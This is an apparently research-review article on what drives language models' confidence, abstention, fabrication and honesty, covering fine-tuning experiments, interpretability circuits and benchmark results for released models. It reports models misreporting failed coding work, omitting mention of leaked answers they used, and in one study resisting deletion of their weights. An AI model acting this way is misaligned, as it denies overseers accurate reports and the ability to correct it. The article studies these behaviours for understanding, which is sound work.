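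Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were consistently misaligned across two runs. Training on false answers or bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than training on insecure code, since *Knowingly Wrong* and Hu and colleagues found large effects in much smaller models.

When misalignment did appear, it usually came late in training. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task and showed no measurable misalignment. Gekhman and colleagues also found that training on unfamiliar facts did little damage if it stopped early. Stopping early seems less reliable when the training data are closer to the behaviour being tested. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiments, it prevented untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases.

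## Training a character of self-doubt or warmth

Fine-tuning a model on false answers may give it a bad character, but it also teaches the model to give false answers, so the two effects are hard to separate. Other researchers have trained models to take on a character using text that teaches no false facts. If such a model then handles factual questions differently, the new character is probably the cause.

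### Six beliefs about oneself

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues drew their characters from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In this model, a core belief about oneself shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and decides whether to try. The researchers used three pairs of opposite beliefs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable.

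The researchers paired 173 everyday situations with questions such as "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o then wrote a short first-person reply reflecting each belief, plus a neutral one, which gave about 343 replies per belief. The researchers trained six versions of each of ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. All six versions were trained on the same situations and questions, and only the replies differed.

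A questionnaire tested whether a belief had spread. It presented 96 new situations with six replies to each, one for every belief. The reply with the highest probability, adjusted for length, counted as the model's choice. On questions unlike those in training, such as how the speaker would cope or why an event happened, models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%.

Fine-tuning on the neutral replies moved three models towards "worthy" by 14 to 24 percentage points. But in each of those models, the version trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the neutral version did, in all 18 combinations of belief and random seed.

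The questionnaire is still fairly weak evidence that the models acquired beliefs. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply got after the prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The model had mostly learned to prefer certain kinds of remark whatever the situation. Tests of behaviour on unrelated tasks are therefore more informative.

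### "I don't know" from a model that knows

For the abstention test, Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and measured the probability the model gave it. They also asked the questions without that option to see which ones each version could answer. The first two columns of numbers below show the average probability of "I don't know" on questions that both versions answered correctly.

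| Model | Trained as capable | Trained as incapable | Gap on these questions | Gap on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 3.1% | 9.8% | 6.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 4.4% | 12.1% | 7.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 3.7% | 12.9% | 9.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6% | 20.3% | 16.7 points | 15.8 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.6% | 14.7% | 11.1 points | 11.9 points |

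The incapable versions were about three to six times as likely to choose "I don't know" on these questions. Without that option, the two versions' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points, so the training changed how often the models declined to answer much more than it changed their ability to answer correctly.

The last two columns show that this abstention did not depend on whether the model knew the answer, because the gap is nearly the same on all questions as on the ones the model gets right. If self-doubt helped a model recognise what it doesn't know, the gap should be larger on questions it gets wrong, and so larger on all questions than on the ones it gets right.

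Abstaining like this is much the same as declining questions at random. It would lower the fabrication rate, but the model would also give fewer correct answers, and the answers it still gave would be no more accurate. Training on refusals can also make a model decline questions it could answer, but that training is at least meant to match refusals to gaps in the model's knowledge.

A lower fabrication rate of this kind would come with less candour, because a model that says "I don't know" when it can pick out the right answer gives a misleading account of what it knows. It is less clear whether this is dishonesty in the narrow sense, since Wu and colleagues did not measure internal confidence on these questions, and some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses.

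They also did not report a fabrication rate for questions the models didn't know. A higher probability for "I don't know" leaves less for the other options, but the published figures don't show how much of the increase came from wrong options. A multiple-choice test also doesn't let a model make up an answer. The comparison is between the incapable and capable versions, so some of the gap may exist because self-assurance made the capable version less willing to abstain than the original model.

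The models probably weren't just copying the phrase "I don't know." It appeared in 4 of the 343 replies written from the incapable belief and in 5 of those written from the worthless one, yet training on the worthless belief affected abstention less in every run. The training data contained no factual questions like those in the test, though three of the 173 situations involved knowing something or being tested.

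### Predicted and unpredicted effects

Before running each behavioural task, the researchers predicted which pair of beliefs would affect it most. Only two of the 17 measures clearly followed the predictions in every set of trained models. Models trained to believe they were incapable chose "I don't know" more often, and models trained to believe they were worthless were less likely to state a need of their own.

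Incapable versions were also 9 to 14 points more likely than capable ones to stop instead of trying again after being told their answer to a math problem was wrong. The researchers had predicted this too, but the belief that they were worthless had almost as large an effect in Llama and Gemma. The test measures persistence rather than willingness to admit errors, since the model did not have to find the mistake itself.

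Another task measured how often models changed their answers after a user pushed back, which is closer to error admission. In Llama, the incapable version changed its answer 11 to 47 percentage points more often than the capable one, depending on the run. In Qwen and Gemma, the two versions barely differed. The reported figures don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so Llama's extra changes could be admissions of error, capitulation or both.

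A model's stated confidence can evidently fall a lot without a matching increase in abstention. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama's incapable version stated confidence about 2.3 points lower than its capable version did, and its worthless version was 2.3 to 2.5 points lower than its worthy version. But the competence beliefs changed abstention by 7 to 9 percentage points, while the worth beliefs changed it by only about 3.

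Training on these beliefs didn't cause emergent misalignment. Each belief-trained version of Llama gave at most one misaligned answer in 800 (0.1%), while versions trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 9% to 17% of the time. A change of character can therefore affect whether a model abstains without making it misaligned.

### Giving the character in a prompt

Wu and colleagues also used the system prompt to describe the belief to an untrained model. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more probability the incapable character gave to "I don't know" than the capable one did.

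| Model | Training | One-sentence prompt | Longer description | Description and 16 example replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 4.4 |

Training had a larger effect than prompting in two of the four models, but a prompt could match or exceed it in the other two. Across the four models and four tasks, at least one prompt reproduced the effect of training in 14 of 16 cases, and both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B. A developer whose system prompt describes a self-deprecating assistant may therefore get some of the same unhelpful abstention.

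*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) also found that training a model on plain statements about what it is can change its behaviour on other questions. Hao and Ho trained five open models on answers about what "I" refers to, and filtered out any preference, intention or value judgement. After training, models taught to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. The study tested choices about the model's own future, so it doesn't show whether such training affects factual answers.

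### Training for warmth

A warm character might reduce accuracy for a different reason, since people often soften or withhold unwelcome facts to be kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on GPT-4o and four open models. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and used GPT-4o to rewrite the replies, aiming to make them warmer without changing their content. Unlike the reactions to everyday events, these conversations included factual questions.

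The researchers then compared each model with its warm version on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on MMLU, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain most of the errors.

The effect of warmth training on errors varied a lot between models and situations. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* gives each model's increase in errors in percentage points.

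| Model | Question alone | User states a false belief | User is sad and states a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

With all conditions analyzed together, the warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief and 7.6 points higher when the user didn't. Increased sycophancy therefore accounts for only about 3.4 points of the 11-point gap.

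Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure stated confidence or treat abstention as an outcome. They excluded refusals from the error rates, except on the conspiracy questions, where they counted a refusal as correct. Warmth training cut Llama-70B's refusals on medical questions from 633 to 50 but raised Mistral-Small's on trivia from 14 to 147. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI", but not "I don't know", so these counts are weak evidence of whether warmth makes a model more likely to admit ignorance.

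### Warmth or fine-tuning

Any fine-tuning can affect a model's accuracy, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Llama-70B answered 85% of plain questions correctly after cold training, compared with 78% before fine-tuning and 74% after warmth training. The conversations and the fine-tuning process alone therefore can't explain the warm models' errors.

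A cold style may improve accuracy, though, which could hide damage from the fine-tuning. A better control would leave the tone unchanged, as Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three smaller models on about 15,900 conversations, with either the original replies or warm rewrites of them. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

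| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, TruthfulQA | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Training on the original replies usually did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between chat data and test questions caused the damage, not warmth. This is a good reason to doubt that warmth causes all the errors in small models, but it doesn't explain why the cold versions of larger models kept their accuracy. The new experiment also used about ten times as many conversations, which could have caused more general damage. Training the larger models on the original, unrewritten replies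 would be the best way to settle the disagreement.

Warmth may still affect honesty. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 prompts closer to the test questions, with replies that were either warm throughout or suited to the subject. The uniformly warm versions scored lower for honesty on MASK in all three models (27% against 42% for Llama, 22% against 51% for Qwen, and 55% against 62% for DeepSeek). However, the other versions had also trained on firm replies to prompts that invited sycophancy, so practice in disagreeing could explain some of the difference.

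### Adapters and full post-training

These characters are artificial because Wu and colleagues trained small adapters on replies that all expressed one belief, while a real assistant learns many traits at once. When they mixed in replies from another belief, the effect became less specific to the target. It also weakened outside the counselling conversation used in training. With no system prompt or an ordinary assistant prompt, it fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. They tested the behavioural effects in only four of the ten models.

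A fuller form of character training may do less damage. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained three open models on 11 personas, including humorous and malevolent ones, with little or no effect on their scores on common ability tests. But such tests can miss the problems described here. The warm models mostly kept their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, and the self-doubting models answered as many questions correctly as the self-assured ones until they could abstain.

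Later training can also remove earlier effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning post-training. A character that developers add early might fade the same way. This seems less likely when a company fine-tunes a finished model to be a companion or counsellor, because no training follows.

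## Confidence, knowledge and abstention inside the model

Training a model to see itself as incapable made it abstain more often but hardly changed its accuracy. To find out why one behaviour can change without another, researchers have looked for the parts of a model that produce each one. If the same parts produced stated confidence, fabrication and abstention, training aimed at one would almost certainly change the others. If different parts produce them, training could change one alone, though it might still change several.

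### Probes, steering and circuits

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands, called activations. A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights define a direction, and the prediction rises as the activations move along it. Because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, researchers also steer the activations along that direction and check whether the output changes.

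Tracing a circuit means finding the components that produce a behaviour. These are mostly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Researchers switch a component off, or replace its output with what it produced for another prompt, and measure how the behaviour changes.

### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. Another asked it to rate its chance of solving the problem, from 0 to 100, without attempting it. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the activations from the solving prompt explained up to 55% of the variation in how often the model got each test question right (an $R^2$ of 0.55). A separate probe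 on the activations from the rating prompt explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

The cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite. Because these two are nearly at right angles, moving the activations along one direction hardly changes the other probe's reading. The model could therefore state high confidence while its activations indicated a likely failure.

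A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself that the two signals are separate, because two random directions in such a large space are also nearly at right angles. The same information can also lie along several directions. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its $R^2$. When they instead removed the ten directions that best predicted confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its $R^2$. The two signals evidently overlap slightly.

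The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the prompt. In another test, the researchers took the difference in average activations between high and low stated confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine between the two differences reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. In the combined response, the direction for higher stated confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy, and steering the model's confidence also reduced its accuracy.

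Their method for improving calibration therefore prompts the model for its confidence in a separate run. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of success, and steering shifts the stated confidence towards that estimate. On the competition problems in MATH, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The models solved the problems without steering, so their answers and accuracy did not change.

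This is good evidence that stated confidence can be changed on its own. Steering took Mistral's average confidence on MATH from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%. But the information that improved calibration came from the probe, so a developer could get much the same benefit by showing users the probe's estimate.

### Components that produce high confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced the circuit behind high stated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For questions the model got wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the right one and measured how much its preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They traced the circuit using cases where this preference fell sharply.

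The circuit consisted mainly of MLP blocks and a few attention heads in the middle and late layers, and was largely the same across three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

A right answer made the model less confident. To test whether correctness mattered, the researchers tried other replacements with Qwen. In one example, Qwen's original answer was that Henry Feilden was an architect.

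| Replacement answer | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements had about the same effect, so the circuit seems to raise confidence in whatever answer the model chose, right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer placed in their own turn. In the replacement experiment, every answer was in the model's turn, so the model must also have distinguished its original choice from the replacements.

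This circuit is insensitive to correctness, but other influences on stated confidence may not be. For some other questions, the right answer raised the model's confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different.

Zhao and colleagues then steered the top ten components away from high confidence during the rating step. On PopQA's factual questions, the best settings lowered ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The improvement was smaller on MMLU's exam questions, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama. The models had already answered, so their accuracy and fabrication rates could not change. The experiment doesn't show what the same steering would do while a model is answering. In Qwen, three of the confidence circuit's top ten components were also among the top ten for recalling facts, so steering them could affect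 recall.

Lower ECE also didn't always make the confidence ratings more useful. Increasing the steering strength for Llama from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The ratings became better calibrated on average but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, a standard correction that uses known answers to adjust the ratings afterwards, achieved lower ECE than steering in all four comparisons. The steering result is mainly useful as evidence about what causes high ratings.

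### Why a model answers when it should abstain

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and makes the model respond that it has too little information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the circuit and allow Claude to answer. The unknown name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so Claude declines to answer which sport he plays. Artificially activating the "known answer" features made Claude answer, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

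On this account, a model fabricates when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it's asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. This is convincing evidence for a few examples, but it doesn't show how many fabrications happen this way. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

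Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, give a different explanation, based on ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that nobody can answer and questions about passages that lack the necessary information, along with answerable ones. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its scores for possible first tokens:

$$\Delta = \max_{\text{answering tokens}} z \;-\; \max_{\text{abstaining tokens}} z$$

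Here $z$ is the score for a token, and abstaining tokens are words that begin replies such as "Unfortunately, I don't have enough information". A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% to 41%. To find the components responsible, the researchers gave every attention head and MLP block an adjustable gate and trained the gates to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The components that mattered made up a median of 5.2% of each model. Those favouring an answer tended to act in earlier layers than those favouring abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

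Making the abstention components up to three times as strong reduced how often the models answered unanswerable questions, from 30% to 20%, and increased how often they declined answerable ones, from 32% to 42%. The models became more cautious but no better at choosing when to abstain, much like the models trained in self-doubt.

However, the circuit contained enough information for better choices. A small classifier trained on the contributions of its individual components chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for $\Delta$, and declined only 13% of the answerable questions. Switching off the components that favoured an answer mostly made the models answer more often, which doesn't fit the simple picture of two opposing groups.

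The two explanations differ on which tendency comes first. In Claude, abstention is the default, and familiarity wrongly turns it off. In the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the tendency to answer builds up first, and the signal to abstain fails to overturn it. Both explanations could be right, since the studies cover different models and different kinds of question. The question about Karpathy was answerable, because he has written papers that Claude could have named, but Nguyen and colleagues say their findings do not cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

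The explanations also suggest different remedies. Claude would need a better test of whether it has learned the particular fact, beyond recognising a name, while the other models would need to better use a signal they already have. Neither explanation depends on how confident the model sounds, which neither study measured.

### Does confidence control abstention?

There is some evidence that confidence and abstention share internal mechanisms. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o and three large open models 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions. The models first had to answer every question, and the token probabilities of their answers provided a measure of internal confidence. The models then rated their confidence separately. When the same questions later included an option to abstain, both measures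 independently helped predict which ones each model would decline.

The researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B's activations. The model abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence. They built the steering direction from the contrast between questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over the abstention option and questions where that preference was weak. The direction therefore included some willingness to answer, which could account for part of the effect.

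Stated confidence also seems to draw on information that forms along with the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models store a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieve it when asked for a rating. Steering the activations at that position changed the rating. The signal was not just a copy of the token probabilities, so a model's stated confidence can differ from those probabilities without being arbitrary.

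The link between stated confidence and abstention can be very weak, though. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models stated 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. They still declined 27% of those questions when the prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for passing and −2 for a wrong answer. The correlation between the percentages and these decisions was −0.07. This result mainly shows that the stated percentages were uninformative, since nearly all of them were close to 100.

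### Similar calibration, different amounts of information

Ghosh and colleagues also compared three measures of confidence on factual and mathematical questions: the label a model chose from five, ranging from "certain" to "no idea"; a probe's estimate from the activations before the answer; and the agreement among ten sampled answers. After recalibration, their expected calibration errors were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043 respectively, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

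Unlike ECE, resolution measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It comes from a standard way of breaking down the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{Resolution} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \overline{\mathrm{acc}}\bigr)^2$$

Here $B_m$ is a group of answers with similar confidence, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}$ is overall accuracy. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, its resolution is zero.

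The figures above cover partly different questions for each measure. The table uses the 842 questions for which all three were available.

| Confidence measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst ECE but the best Brier score, and twice the resolution of stated confidence. Stated confidence had a low ECE because, after recalibration, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%.

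The study also gives a reason to be careful with probes. Its probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and on factual questions they usually worked from the earliest layers. But in 9 of 11 cases, a classifier that saw only the question's words did at least as well as the earliest successful probe. That probe may have recognised types of question that are hard for the model. Probes in later layers did better than this classifier, so they probably captured something more. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe also reads the activations before the model answers, and some of its success could come from recognising difficult kinds of problem.

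### From separate directions to separate training

Researchers can change the confidence these models state without changing their answers. Ordinary training may not change the two separately, though. It adjusts many parameters at once and can move a model along two separate directions if the data or the reward favours both. In *Knowingly Wrong*, for example, training on false answers shifted models along the persona vectors for both dishonesty and overconfidence.

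Few studies compare a model's internal workings before and after training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does so, mainly for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The direction separating true statements from false ones was very similar in the base and post-trained models, but the direction for refusing harmful requests differed. "Entropy neurons", which affect how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, were also largely the same, so they don't explain the change in internal confidence.

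Other directions also survive post-training. Miao and Ungar used the stated-confidence direction from the base version of Llama to steer the post-trained version, and its average stated confidence fell from 88% to 11%. Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used tools trained on a base model to find directions that represent whether the model knows a name. Steering along these directions changed whether the chat version declined to answer, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposed an existing signal.

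Post-training may therefore change how existing signals affect the output more than it creates new ones. But these comparisons cover all of post-training, so they can't show what happens when developers train for one trait. Ghosh and colleagues had planned to compare confidence in a base model and its finished version, but the base model used almost only two of the five labels. Most of the evidence also comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none of these studies tested whether models admit errors. The closest evidence on that question comes from Yang and Jia, who found that steering a model's belief in an answer controls whether it retracts the answer.

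Leng and colleagues trained one model with a corrected reward model and one without, and comparing the two would allow a more direct test. Researchers could check whether the correction changed only the signals behind stated confidence or also those behind abstention and factual recall. They could then repeat the training while blocking changes along the stated-confidence direction, much as Nadaf did with persona directions. If abstention and fabrication still changed as much as before, stated confidence would not be what links them.

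## What released models show

Researchers can retrain an open model or examine its internals, but most people use commercial models that only the developer can change. Published evaluations show how these models behave, but this evidence is observational because two releases can differ in size, data, post-training and how long they reason before answering. Developers disclose little about these differences. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes their training data only as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. Anthropic adds that it trains Claude to answer when it is confident and to decline when it isn't, but an outsider can't tell which part of the training caused a particular change in behaviour.

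### How AA-Omniscience scores a guess

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, which tests what models know without web search. Jackson and colleagues used an AI agent to write factual questions from reliable sources, and people then reviewed the questions. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

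If a model gets $C$ of $N$ questions right and $I$ wrong, its two main scores are

$$\text{index} = 100\,\frac{C-I}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{I}{N-C}$$

An index of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right.

Even when the benchmark launched in November 2025, different models led on accuracy and on avoiding hallucination. Jackson and colleagues reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at only 4.8, because it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, less than a third of the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on both accuracy and the index but 15th on avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

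Artificial Analysis cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions in version 1.1. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published and added new ones, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. The latest standings, in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, date from the start of November 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9.

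For each model in the table below, Artificial Analysis gives the index and either accuracy or the hallucination rate. The other figures follow from the definitions and are approximate.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
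| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

On the original version, Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate was 25 points higher. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly, which made the divisor smaller, and it attempted most of the remaining questions instead of declining them. The rate can rise without any new wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong and declines 10. If it later answers those 10 correctly, its hallucination rate rises from 69% (22 of 32) to 100% (22 of 22).

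Gemini 4 Carbon scored about 9 points lower in accuracy than Fable 5.1 on version 1.1, but Fable 5.1 gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it attempted. If it had declined questions at random, answering all of them would have given it an accuracy of about 93%, far above the best on the leaderboard, so it evidently declined more often on questions it would have got wrong. Some of Fable 5.1's answers may have come from an older Claude, because its safeguards pass certain prompts to that model.

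A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It wasn't among the top three on the index, where third place scored 46, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. Jackson and colleagues list MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%, in the September standings for the original version. A model with about a billion parameters can't answer many of these questions correctly, so it presumably declined to answer nearly all of them.

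OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in those September standings with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. It was not in the top three for accuracy, where third place scored 65%, so it got at most about 21% of the questions wrong, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra therefore reached almost the same index with fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

### From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Mythos 5

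Successive models from one developer make a somewhat better comparison, since the developer can run the same tests on each. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use and Mythos is for vetted users. Most of Anthropic's honesty tests used Mythos.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on four sets of factual questions, including AA-Omniscience, and scored it by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Mythos 5 scored well ahead of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, on all four. Opus 4.8 had improved on its predecessors mainly by abstaining when it was uncertain, while Mythos 5 improved by getting more answers right. Mythos 5 also gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 on three of the four sets. It is the better choice for a user who considers a wrong answer as bad as a right answer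 is good, but a user who needs to avoid errors might prefer Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also tested whether the models would make something up when they lacked what they needed to answer. In one set of 500 prompts, the user asked the model to run code or read a file without giving it a tool to do so. In another 500, the prompt referred to something missing, such as a file that wasn't attached. The table shows how often each model avoided making something up.

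| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

Anthropic thinks both these results and the factual ones occur because Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. This explanation fits the comparison with Opus 4.8, but it fits less well with Mythos Preview, an earlier model whose rate of wrong answers was similar to Mythos 5's on most of the factual sets. Mythos 5 invented missing references three times as often as Mythos Preview (18% against 6%), but it was slightly less likely to pretend that it had used a tool.

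Mythos 5 could also be very cautious. When Anthropic asked it for the exact command for a program it had not seen in training, with no way to look it up, the model always admitted that it didn't know. If a single tendency to attempt answers explained both this result and the model's behavior when an attachment is missing, that tendency would have to be weaker here.

Two tests with false statements from users also ranked the models differently. In the factual test, Anthropic asked about something that doesn't exist, first directly and then in a question that assumed it existed. Opus 4.8 rejected the false premise most consistently, followed by Mythos 5. In the other test, the user proposed a wrong answer to a science or mathematics problem, and Mythos 5 reached the right answer more often than any of the Opus models. This suggests that Mythos 5 gives in to users less, but a model that is better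 at the problems would also score higher.

### Reporting failures and leaked answers

To test whether models admit errors, Anthropic showed them a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked for a summary of the work. Opus 4.8 was the most likely to report the failures. Mythos 5 was slightly less honest than Opus 4.8 but much more honest than the other Claude models tested. Earlier models had given dishonest summaries more than half the time.

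Mythos 5 fabricated more than Opus 4.8 and was slightly worse at reporting failures. But the sessions came from earlier training runs rather than its own work. In those runs, the model had misled the user in its final summary, and Anthropic selected them to encourage dishonest summaries.

Another test gave models access to Anthropic's internal systems, where they could come across leaked answers to problems they were solving. Calling the use of leaked information "cheating" in the system prompt made every Claude model less likely to mention it in the final explanation. Even when the prompt asked for leaks to be reported, Mythos 5 failed to report them in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen them. Nearly all the models' admissions came readily once a follow-up message asked directly, so a developer can get quite different admission rates from the same model by changing when it asks.

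### From Claude Mythos 5 to Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic released an updated model, again in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. One possible explanation is that Mythos 5.1 started answering questions on which it had about an even chance of being right. Another is that it learned some new answers and became more careless with others.

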